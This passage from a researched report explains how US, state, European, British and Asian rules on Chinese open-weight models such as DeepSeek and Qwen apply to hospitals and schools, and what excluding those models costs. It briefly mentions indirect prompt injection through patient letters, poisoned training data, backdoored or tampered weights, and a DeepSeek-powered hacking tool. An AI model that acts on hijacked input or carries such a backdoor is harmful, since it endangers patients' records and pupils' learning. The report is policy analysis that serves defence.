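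Other wording can exclude downloaded weights. One Senate bill would have agencies remove the DeepSeek application and any later application or service from High-Flyer or a company it owns, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. A weight file that an agency downloads from Hugging Face and runs with its own software is not an application or service in the usual sense. A lawyer could argue either way, but the bill's drafters were evidently thinking of phone apps.

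The Energy Department has reportedly extended its DeepSeek restriction to downloaded weights. Several universities run national laboratories for the department, so their staff may be banned from using local copies in laboratory work but not in teaching.

### The clause for companies that sell AI to the government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, spent 2026 writing a standard contract clause for AI that is broader than rules naming DeepSeek. The first draft would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", without defining the term, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The June draft replaced this requirement with a duty to "maximize" the use of models developed and run by companies incorporated in the United States.

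The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the draft still barred companies directed or controlled by an adversary government from developing the core model, but let contractors use incidental foreign parts such as open-source components. GSA based its list of adversaries on a Commerce Department regulation that includes China.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October, one day before DHS published its order. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. GSA distinguishes open-weight models from "fully open" ones, whose architecture, code and training data are also open to public inspection.

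Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a main contractor need not pass the foreign-control terms down to the supplier of a fully open model. Open-weight models get no such exception. The leading Chinese developers do not publish their training data, so their models do not qualify, and neither do OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama. GSA's distinction is reasonable, since an auditor who has the training data can at least search it for poisoned pages.

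It is less clear how the terms would apply to a self-hosted Chinese model. Under the final wording, the duty to pass terms down covers only subcontractors that handle government data. Alibaba handles no data when an American supplier runs Qwen on its own servers, so it may not count as a subcontractor. But the exception for fully open models would have little purpose if the clause already excluded developers of downloaded weights. During the consultation, NVIDIA, which publishes open models, pressed GSA to make obligations "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA seems to have accepted this for subcontractors without settling what it means for weights. A supplier would need a written answer from the contracting officer.

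GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let it skip the usual rulemaking. A formal process with public comment will follow, so the wording could change again. Meanwhile, a state hospital could borrow the term that gives the contractor seven days to tell the government about any material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. A similar term would have helped a hospital whose supplier relied on DeepSeek's hosted V4-Pro in September.

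### State bans, public universities and their hospitals

A state ban is more likely than the federal order to affect an American university or its hospital. The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek within a few weeks of the app's sudden popularity in January 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes these bans, along with bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also cover other Chinese AI models.

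Virginia's executive order bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state devices, and contractors from doing so on equipment that the state owns or leases. It also bars everyone from doing so through a wireless network that the state owns, operates or maintains.

The last part applies even to people who have no connection with the state government. Public universities such as George Mason are state institutions, so a student who opened the DeepSeek app on a personal phone over campus wifi would break the rule, as would a patient who did so on the guest network in a state university's hospital. The ban on downloading also covers weights. A researcher who downloaded V4.1-Flash over the campus network would break the rule before running the model. A student who downloaded the file at home and ran it offline on a personal laptop in the library would not, a distinction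 that has little to do with the danger to the university.

New York's governor announced a ban on downloading the DeepSeek "application" to devices and networks that the state's technology office manages. "Application" doesn't clearly include a downloaded weight file, and many universities and hospitals manage their own networks. An IT director at a public university therefore needs to read the state's rule rather than rely on a news report that the state has "banned DeepSeek".

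Like the federal order, most of these rules name only one developer, so an agency barred from using DeepSeek can easily switch to Qwen. In January 2026, Texas added Alibaba and several other Chinese technology companies to its list of products that state agencies may not use on their devices. This prevents the switch to Qwen but makes hidden derivatives a bigger problem, because a Texas university hospital that buys a renamed derivative of an Alibaba model may break the rule without knowing it.

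### Restrictions outside the United States

Taiwan's ban is the most relevant to schools. At the end of January 2025, its Ministry of Digital Affairs told central and local agencies, state-owned companies and public schools not to use DeepSeek, citing the risk that information would cross the border to China. That concern doesn't apply to a local copy, but the ban refers to DeepSeek in general terms, so a school that wanted to install one would need to ask whether the ban covers it. Taiwan also has more reason than most places to worry about what a Chinese model would teach pupils about history.

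In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued a warning about DeepSeek's apps, website and programming interface, and the government barred state bodies from using them. Organisations under the country's cybersecurity law, which include larger hospitals, must consider the warning in their risk assessments. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally with no contact with the company's servers.

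Of the rules described here, the Czech exception for local copies best fits the reason for the restriction. NÚKIB's main worry was that DeepSeek's servers would receive the data, and a local copy removes that problem. But the exception doesn't mean NÚKIB has tested the model and found it safe. A Prague hospital that uses the exception still faces agent hijacking, inherited censorship and tampered copies, because none of these depends on a connection to DeepSeek.

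South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over its data collection and the risk of leaks, as The Korea Times reports. The country's privacy regulator also had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app for about two months. Neither measure stopped Korean developers from building on Chinese weights.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal bodies that same month to remove DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" and to prevent anyone from installing them. "Products" is broad enough to include weights. The direction doesn't bind most public hospitals and schools because the states run them. Several states issued their own bans, so a hospital in Adelaide has to check South Australia's rules.

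Data protection authorities in Italy and Germany acted against DeepSeek rather than its users. In January 2025, Italy's regulator ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it transfers user data to China. These decisions don't apply to a clinic in Milan or Berlin that runs the weights itself, since it sends DeepSeek no data, but they are a clear reason not to put patient data into the app.

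British ministers did not ban DeepSeek's app when it arrived in early 2025, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said people should make their own choices about it. Britain does have a general power that could reach schools and hospitals. Under the Procurement Act 2023, ministers can put a company on a debarment list on national security grounds, and public bodies, including NHS trusts, must then exclude it from the contracts the listing describes. But the power applies to companies that bid for public contracts and the subcontractors they plan to use. DeepSeek makes no bid when a hospital downloads its weights for free, and it isn't a subcontractor in any ordinary sense when a British supplier builds a product on them. A debarment would therefore keep DeepSeek's paid services out of the NHS but might not cover its weights.

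### Europe's proposal on high-risk suppliers

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make parts of the voluntary 5G toolbox binding and extend them beyond telecoms. It would let the EU identify countries that pose a serious risk to technology supply chains, designate high-risk suppliers from those countries, and require organisations in 18 critical sectors, including health and public administration, to keep those suppliers' components out of important systems. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it can take effect.

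Ordinary schools are not among the 18 sectors. The proposal takes its list from the NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law. NIS2 lets each country decide whether to include educational institutions and suggests including those that do critical research. A university hospital in Leuven would probably have to comply, but a nearby secondary school would not.

Whether the Commission's approach would cover downloaded weights depends largely on details that regulators have yet to settle. They would need to decide whether weights still count as a supplier's component after another company has fine-tuned and renamed them, and which hospital systems are important enough to cover. A model that sets the order in which an emergency department sees its patients is much closer to a 5G core than one that drafts letters on an isolated server. One advantage of the Commission's approach over the American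 order is that it would judge suppliers by written criteria, which would apply to Alibaba and Moonshot as well as DeepSeek.

### How the rules compare

| Jurisdiction | Who must comply | App or service | Weights | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, DeepSeek order | Federal civilian agencies, and contractors in their work for them | Yes | Yes, on an ordinary reading | Yes, but with unclear limits |
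| US, defence act | Defense Department and its contractors, and intelligence agencies' security systems | Yes | Probably, at least in defence | Unclear |
| US, GSA clause | Companies that sell AI to federal agencies | Subject to foreign-control terms | No exception for open-weight models | Unclear |
| Virginia | State employees, contractors and anyone on a state wireless network | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
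| Taiwan | Public bodies, including public schools | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Czech Republic | State bodies. Other regulated organisations must assess the risk | Yes | Exempt if run locally with no contact with DeepSeek | Probably the same |
| South Korea | Government bodies | Yes | Not the stated concern | No |
| Australia | Federal bodies, with separate state rules | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
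| Italy and Germany | DeepSeek and the app stores | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Nobody in early 2025, but ministers can debar a supplier | Only after a debarment | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU proposal | Organisations in critical sectors, including health | If the EU designates the supplier | Undecided | Undecided |

The entries for derivatives are the vaguest, even though a hospital or school is more likely to use a derivative built into a product than to download the original model. Regulators can restrict an app by naming it, but to restrict derivatives they have to define how much further training it takes before a model no longer counts as Chinese. None of the governments above has done so. A supplier's signed bill of materials is the best available evidence that a buyer under any of these rules tried to comply.

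### What could change next

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party ended their November 2026 joint report with five groups of recommendations. The committees want the government to build an American alternative, "know what is running", share information about threats, "impose costs on illicit extraction", and set lasting rules with allies. The recommendations have no legal force until Congress or an agency adopts them.

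The second group deserves the most attention from hospitals and schools. Requiring suppliers to disclose the base model would help buyers under every rule in the table, as well as buyers that face no ban but want to test for a Chinese model's particular weaknesses. The committees complain that nobody can see where the derivatives have gone, and disclosure would do more to address that than another list of banned names.

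A ban on purchases would do less to stop attackers from using Chinese models, which also worries the committees, because attackers aren't bound by such rules. The committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers more than a year and a half earlier.

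The recommendation on extraction is based partly on a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI. According to Bot Mutiny, the advisory's main accusation is that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had been copying the abilities of American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call this malicious distillation. The companies allegedly sent American models millions of requests and collected billions of tokens of answers.

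The committees go further and find that much of the apparent Chinese progress depends on such copying. The amount of text copied isn't enough to show whether that is true. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.03% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. But developers use answers from stronger models in the later stages of training, when small amounts of text can change a model a great deal, as in Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment.

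Distillation doesn't in itself make a model more dangerous to a patient or a pupil. For a public buyer, the accusation matters mostly because it gives Washington a reason to act against five companies besides DeepSeek, and it may do so through trade law. The consequences would depend heavily on which list or power officials chose:

- **The Entity List** already includes Z.ai, and Americans can still download GLM. A listing for DeepSeek or Moonshot would likewise not forbid a hospital to run their weights, though it could scare off software vendors that build on them.
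- **The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers**, which it used against Kaspersky in 2024, cover transactions by private buyers and can extend to the use of a product. This is the likeliest way for a federal rule to bind private hospitals and schools directly. Sharma's doubts about whether the government could lawfully ban downloads would apply here, and officials would have great difficulty finding copies that people already hold.

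China objects to the restrictions as a whole. After DHS published its order, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect the rights of Chinese companies. This objection is weak against restrictions on the app, which sends users' prompts to a country where the state can demand them. It is stronger against a rule that bans isolated local copies almost entirely because of concerns about data transfer. DHS could respond by publishing evidence about the models themselves, or by using the existing exceptions process to let agencies keep local copies that pass CISA's review.

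## What do health and education rules ask of any AI supplier?

Most health and education rules cover where personal data goes, whether the product is safe and who checks its output. They seldom require a supplier to tell the hospital or school which base model it uses. A company could therefore sell a renamed derivative of Alibaba's Qwen and answer every standard question truthfully without disclosing the model's origin.

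The EU's AI Act comes closest to closing this gap. But its main duties for medical and school products start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the most useful information will go to regulators rather than buyers.

### NHS requirements for AI note-writers

Some of the most detailed health guidance covers ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, tells each organisation to assign a clinical safety officer before it adopts a scribe.

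The safety standard DCB0129 requires the supplier to look for ways its product could harm patients, and DCB0160 requires the hospital to do the same for the product as it will be used there. Each must keep a hazard log of what could go wrong, why, and what would prevent it, and write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital must also assess the effect on patients' privacy, make sure clinicians approve the product's output, and monitor errors using its own data as well as the supplier's. The supplier's obligations still apply during a pilot, which may last up to four months.

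Buyers can start with NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which had 30 suppliers in October 2026. Suppliers submit evidence that they meet the registry's criteria, including an assessment against the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the NHS's standard checklist for digital products. NHS England checks only that the evidence is complete and leaves assurance to the local buyer, which is a lot to ask of a small practice. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint about AI scribes in British primary care, reports that clinicians lack support to verify suppliers' claims about regulatory status and data governance.

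NHS England also gives buyers a long list of questions to ask suppliers. The questions cover how the product records speech, whether staff can correct the transcript, where the data goes and how long the supplier keeps it, but not which language model the product uses to write the note.

### When a note-writer becomes a medical device

Device law puts only some products under a regulator. In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, set out which products count as devices. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device. Nor is one that drafts a discharge letter or matches clinical codes to conditions mentioned aloud. A product that suggests diagnoses is a device, even if it carries an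 on-screen disclaimer to the contrary.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions, labels and advertising. In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes work identically, but one is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that regulators could treat similar technologies differently because of their marketing. The college's complaint is really about the law, since the MHRA is applying the legal definition. But the college is right that a doctor may base a diagnosis on a summary whatever its maker intended.

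The base model does not affect the result of this test. A supplier could replace an American model with a Qwen derivative, and the product would remain outside device law as long as its purpose stayed the same.

The referral assistant described earlier is more likely than a plain scribe to count as a medical device, because it suggests how urgently a patient needs care. The version that updates records by itself also resembles the MHRA's example of an agent that saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review. In Britain, devices in class IIa or above need certification from an outside body. That body may learn about the base model from the manufacturer's technical file, but the hospital doesn't normally receive it.

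American law makes a similar distinction. In 2016, Congress excluded administrative software from the definition of a medical device, along with some decision-support tools whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. Manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet must now give the FDA a software bill of materials that includes open-source components. This list could reveal that a device uses a Chinese base model, but the requirement refers to software components, and it is unclear whether a file of weights is one.

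### Worked example: a note-writer built on Qwen

Suppose a British company downloads a Qwen derivative that another developer has published under a new name. The company fine-tunes it on consultation notes, adds speech recognition, and sells it to a hospital as an ambient scribe. It runs the system in a British data centre, so Alibaba receives no data. The company answers each NHS question honestly but volunteers nothing more.

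| Step | What the hospital receives | Does it learn the base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier registry | Evidence of compliance and of benefits in the NHS | Not from the published criteria |
| Device status | Confirmation that a plain scribe is not a device | No |
| Supplier's safety case | Hazards, causes and controls | Only if the supplier lists the model as a cause |
| Privacy assessment | Data flows and the companies that handle patient data | No, because Alibaba handles none |
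| Security checks | Certificates for the supplier's systems | No |
| NHS England's product questions | Functions, data storage and links to patient records | No |
| Contract | Any rights the hospital negotiates over model changes | Only if the contract requires it |
| Hospital's own safety case and monitoring | Its own hazard log and error rates | No, though errors may prompt the question |

The registry entry is the least certain. According to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*, NHS England planned to include criteria specific to language models, and suppliers download the full application pack from a procurement portal. NHS organisations can view the evidence each supplier submitted, so a hospital should look there for the model's name before asking the supplier.

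A safety officer could better pursue the question through the supplier's safety case, by asking what might cause the scribe to leave out something the patient said. If the supplier knows that it uses a Qwen derivative, an honest answer should cover what the base model might refuse or soften, such as details in a Uyghur patient's account of detention. But the risk won't appear in the hazard log if the supplier has never considered it, or can't consider it because it doesn't know where its model came from.

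The NHS requirements do more to limit the damage a model can cause than to reveal which model a product uses. A clinician who reads every note can catch mistakes, as the clerk can with the referral assistant, although NHS England warns that staff may trust the output too readily. It also warns about indirect prompt injection (also called agent hijacking), which could affect a scribe that draws on letters in the patient's record.

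Hospitals that run a model themselves get little extra guidance. NHS England says that on-premises models "also carry risks" and advises managing them with appropriate controls, but it doesn't mention checksums, tampered copies or the origin of the weights.

The most useful requirement for provenance is in NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS chief executives that the head of the MHRA also signed. It says boards should make sure contracts let them monitor performance, audit compliance and deal with new risks throughout the contract, including when the AI model is updated. A hospital could use these rights to require a new model bill of materials at each update. Without such a term, the supplier could switch from Llama to Qwen and describe the change as an improvement in accuracy.

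### Privacy law follows the data

Data protection law applies to the organisations that handle personal data, so the privacy assessment would name Alibaba only if the company used Alibaba's hosted service.

Patients learn even less about an AI scribe than the hospital does. *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (Digital Health, 2026) reports that NHS England's April privacy guidance, developed with input from Britain's data protection regulator, doesn't require explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care but makes transparency essential. A hospital can meet this requirement by telling patients what the product records, what it produces and who will use the result.

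In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires a hospital to sign a contract with any company that handles patient information on its behalf, and that company must sign similar contracts with subcontractors that handle the information. The requirement covers a firm that hosts the scribe, but not a developer that only publishes the weights. HIPAA's security rule also requires hospitals to analyse threats to the integrity of electronic records. A thorough analysis would consider what a hijacked model could write in a patient's record, and might lead the hospital to ask which model the scribe uses, though the rule doesn't require it to ask.

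Since January 2025, a separate American rule has required developers of certified electronic record systems to give users details of the training data and testing behind the predictive tools they supply. The required disclosures have no separate entry for a base model, and in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping them. A hospital would need to check whether they still apply and whether they cover a tool that only drafts notes.

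Like HIPAA, American student privacy law can leave out the company that developed an AI model. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a school can share pupils' records with a contractor without parental consent if, among other conditions, it keeps direct control over how the contractor uses them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers online services that collect data from children under 13, and its amended rules require them to identify third parties that receive the data. A tutoring company that runs Qwen on its own servers would have no reason to list Alibaba under either law.

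Health New Zealand, the country's public health service, relies more on approving each tool. Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI* reports that staff may not enter patient information into any language model the service hasn't approved, or use such tools for clinical decisions or advice to individual patients. The ban on unapproved models would apply both to DeepSeek's app and to a copy of the model on a doctor's own laptop. An expert group advises on proposed uses. The listed risks include biased training data and poor support for te reo Māori, the Māori language, both of which depend on the base model. The group could easily ask which base model a product uses, but the published summary doesn't mention a duty to disclose it.

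### England's standards for school AI

England's school standards go further than the NHS guidance on what an AI product should and shouldn't do. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), updated on 19 January 2026, sets standards mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. The standards are guidance, but in its staff training the department tells teachers to always follow them.

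They begin by stating that some standards "need to be met further up the supply chain", and that the company dealing with the school is responsible for assuring that this happens. If a product is built on someone else's model, the supplier can hardly do that without knowing which base model the product uses, but it does not have to tell the school which one it is.

Suppose a company sells a history tutor for 13-year-olds, built on a Qwen derivative and hosted in Britain. The relevant standards would work as follows:

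| Standard | Does the school learn the base model? | Would it catch slanted history? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose, age group and subject | No | No |
| Filters for harmful content, including in other languages | No | Unlikely, because a false account of Tiananmen Square would look harmless |
| Protection against jailbreaks | No | No |
| Safety tests for new versions or models | Only if the supplier shares the details | Only if the tests include such questions |
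| Privacy notice, including where data is processed | No | No |
| Tests with realistic users and uses | No | Only if the tests include such questions |
| Risk assessment and published safety policies | Only if the supplier considers the model's origin | Only if the supplier considers censorship |
| Records of prompts and answers | No | Yes, if teachers read the relevant answers |
| No manipulation of users | No | Possibly |

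The standards protect schools better against crude risks than against subtle ones. FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek V4-Pro suggest that an unfiltered Chinese model could struggle to meet the standard on jailbreaks. A supplier would have to add filters and test them. The standards also cover self-harm and pupils' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The rules cover political slant less clearly. The ban on manipulation includes "deceiving or misleading the user", but the examples around it concern flattery, pressure and unjustified confidence, so a supplier could argue that a mistaken caption doesn't count. Maintained schools have a clearer duty under the Education Act 1996, which requires them to prevent the promotion of partisan political views in teaching and to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of political issues. This gives head teachers good reason to ask how the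 tutor answers questions about Taiwan, but the supplier may never have considered the duty because it falls on the school.

The recordkeeping standard requires suppliers to keep pupils' prompts and the tutor's responses. A history department could therefore check for a slant by asking for all the answers about modern China and reading them at the end of term. This would work even if nobody knew the tutor used Qwen, but pupils would already have read the answers.

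A school that downloads a model and builds its own tutor has no supplier to give it assurances. It would know which base model the tutor uses, but it would have to provide the filters, alerts and usage limits itself.

### Limits on pupils' use in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts are keeping most generative AI away from pupils. In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade, about 600,000 children, according to Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. Los Angeles removed access for all pupils on district-issued devices.

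These limits apply whatever the model's origin, and they reduce the risk that a pupil will learn slanted history from a chatbot. But teachers can still use AI to write lessons, so a slanted worksheet could reach the same class. New York high schools can also still give pupils an AI tutor.

The limits also depend on knowing which products contain generative AI. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that it appears in presentation software, translation tools and programs that read text aloud. Google also puts AI summaries in its search results, and Los Angeles responded by telling pupils not to interact with them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that favours caution, says giving up on a ban because AI is everywhere is "a lazy argument". That is fair, since a district can block the obvious chatbots even if it misses a few features. But a district that struggles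 to find the AI in its software will have even more trouble identifying the base model, and neither limit requires suppliers to name it.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to how they are used. High-risk uses in education include deciding admissions, evaluating what pupils have learned and detecting cheating in tests. A tutor that marks answers and uses the marks to choose the next lesson would probably be high-risk, but a tool that drafts quizzes for a teacher probably wouldn't. Medical software is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is usually the case for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

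The EU delayed these rules in July 2026, shortly before many of them were due to apply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Products already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, and replacing the base model might well count as such a change.

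Public hospitals and schools need to be careful with a third date. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use. In the regulation, that date appears in an article on systems already on the market, so a public school that buys a new marking system in 2028 shouldn't assume its supplier has until 2030.

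Once the high-risk duties apply, they will address the base model more directly than the British or American rules do. Suppliers will have to protect their systems against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Their technical documentation will have to explain how they used or modified other companies' pre-trained systems, so it should identify Qwen. Regulators will be able to demand this documentation, and an outside assessor will see it for many medical devices. Buyers will receive instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, but these will not be explicitly required to name the base model.

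Until then, some lighter duties apply. Since August 2026, suppliers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. A pupil using an AI tutor must be told that it is a machine, for example, but this rule does not require the supplier to say who trained it.

### Open models and those who modify them

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must also normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The EU's template for this summary includes a list of the main websites the developer collected text from, which could help an auditor look for poisoned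 pages.

The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. V3 could therefore qualify for the exemption, but a larger flagship model might not. A model under a restrictive custom licence might not qualify either.

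A company that fine-tunes an open model can become the provider of a new general-purpose model and have to publish its own summary. The template for that summary calls for the name of the original model, which a hospital needs to know. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Where the original figure is unknown, the cut-off for ordinary models is a third of 10²³ calculations.

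If the note-writing company fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 50 million tokens, it would use about 6 × 7 billion × 50 million, or 2.1 × 10¹⁸, calculations. That is roughly 1/16,000 of the cut-off. So the companies most likely to hide a base model through ordinary fine-tuning and renaming probably won't have to disclose it this way.

Changing a model's purpose can bring much heavier duties than changing its weights. A school that sets up a general chatbot to grade exams can become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never fine-tunes the model. The school would then be responsible for the testing and documentation it might have expected from a supplier.

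The amended Act could also make open models awkward to use in high-risk products. The provider of such a product must have a written agreement with whoever supplies its AI model, covering the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. The law exempts people who publish free open-source tools, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. Read literally, the law would require a European company that built an exam-marking system on Qwen to have an agreement with Alibaba, and the July amendments allow fines for failing to have one. It is unclear whether an open licence could count as an agreement, since licences such as MIT promise no technical help. A cautious company might prefer a model whose developer will sign a contract.

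### The missing question about provenance

Regulators' silence about base models is defensible for ordinary errors, which testing can find whatever the model's origin. If a scribe writes accurate notes, protects patients' data and has a clinician checking its work, the hospital may not care who trained the model. Judging a product by its results works less well for a backdoor or censored subject that the tests don't cover. It also doesn't help a Texas university hospital that must avoid Alibaba's products, or a hospital trying to work out whether a newly discovered flaw in Qwen affects its scribe.

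Jiang and colleagues' review of Chinese hospitals suggests that buyers often don't raise such risks themselves. Only five of the 58 DeepSeek disclosures identified potential risks and ways to deal with them. Jiang and colleagues call for existing rules to cover the companies that adapt these models and the hospitals that use them.

In England, regulators could ask suppliers to name the base model without new laws. NHS England could add the base model to its questions for suppliers of ambient scribes. The Department for Education has consulted on a certification scheme for educational technology and AI products. The scheme could require applicants to name the base model and report when it changes, so that each school wouldn't have to ask.

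## What does refusing Chinese models cost?

A hospital or school that refuses Chinese models loses little if it wants a small model for letters or quizzes, because American and European developers publish free models that run on similar hardware. It loses more if it wants one of the most capable models on its own servers, because the usual replacement is a closed American service. In 2026, US government orders twice cut customers off from one such service at short notice.

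### The case against exclusion

Opponents of exclusion point first to the risks it would not remove, such as agent hijacking, tampered copies and criminals' own use of Chinese weights. If exclusion leaves staff with an approved tool that is too weak or too expensive, some doctors will paste notes into a chatbot on their phones, which is worse for patients' privacy than using an isolated copy of Qwen.

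A buyer that refuses Chinese models has few alternatives among the largest open models. Hugging Face's summer survey found that most of the largest open models released by American organisations were reworked Chinese models, so a buyer that also refuses derivatives loses many of the American models too. Sharma argues that American laboratories treat open models as a side project, except for NVIDIA, which wants to sell chips.

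Supporters of exclusion have a good argument that hospitals and schools would lose little capability for routine paperwork. Defenders of Chinese models often say that trailing the best closed models by a few months hardly matters for this work. If so, it also hardly matters if an American open model trails a Chinese one by about as much. The argument is weaker for demanding work, such as analyzing attack logs, for which Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2.

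### Open models from outside China

The table compares two Chinese models with five alternatives. The memory figures use the formula given earlier and leave out working memory.

| Model | Developer and release | Weights | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba, December 2026 | 35 billion | 18 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek, September 2026 | 552 billion | 276 GB |
| MedGemma 27B | Google, May 2025 | 27 billion | 14 GB |
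| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA, December 2025 | 32 billion | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | 117 billion | 59 GB |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions, September 2025 | 70 billion | 35 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France), December 2025 | 675 billion | 338 GB |

A clinic that refuses Qwen4 needs no extra hardware, because MedGemma and Nemotron 3 Nano fit on the same kind of graphics card. But the alternatives listed are at least nine months older than either Chinese model, so a buyer should look for their successors before comparing quality.

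The universities and supercomputing centre that built Apertus published its training data and code, which no leading Chinese developer does. But Apertus is less capable than the leading Chinese models. On general-knowledge tests, its developers found it roughly level with Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024.

Health benchmarks suggest that the cost of refusal depends on the size of the buyer's machine. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, and an AI model grades the answers against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI reported scores for its own models in the summer of 2025, and the Chinese company Baichuan reported the other two:

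| Model | Origin | Open weights | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 (32 billion weights) | China | Yes | 60.1% |
| o3 | US | No | 59.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | Yes | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | Yes | 53.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | Yes | 42.5% |

A hospital with a data-centre processor could run gpt-oss-120b and lose almost nothing by refusing Chinese models. A clinic with one consumer graphics card would lose more, because gpt-oss-20b scored nearly 18 points lower than Baichuan-M2, a derivative of Qwen. Baichuan trained M2 on graded criteria much like the benchmark's, so the score may overstate its ability.

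The clinic could also have tried MedGemma. Google reported in 2025 that the 27-billion-weight version scored 87.7% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. That score was within three points of DeepSeek R1's, and MedGemma costs about a tenth as much to run. Google tells developers to validate the model for their own purpose before any clinical use.

None of these scores measures how well a model summarises a referral letter, so a hospital still needs to test models on its own letters. Schools have even less evidence, because exam-style benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a problem, which is a poor guide to whether it can teach a child to solve one.

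### What the price difference comes to

Closed American models can cost ten or more times as much per token as Chinese ones, but the sums are small for a single hospital task. Suppose a hospital summarises 1,000 letters a day and each summary takes 500 tokens, or 182.5 million tokens a year. At the hosted prices quoted earlier, and excluding the charge for reading the letters, a year's output would cost about $110 with DeepSeek, $800 with GLM-5.2 and $9,100 with Anthropic's Fable 5, a difference much smaller than a clerk's salary.

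An agent that searches records and checks its own work might produce 100 times as much text. A year of that would cost about $80,000 with GLM-5.2 and $910,000 with Fable 5, a difference that could decide whether the project goes ahead. But few hospitals would need the most expensive American model for every step, and American companies sell cheaper ones.

Self-hosting removes most of the price difference. The weights of gpt-oss are as free as Qwen's, and a server costs the same whichever model it runs.

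### The order to stop using Claude

A closed American service avoids most of the risks that come from a model's Chinese origin, but it leaves the buyer dependent on the company that provides it and on the US government. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude.

The dispute was about warfare and surveillance, not health or education. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused on the 26th.

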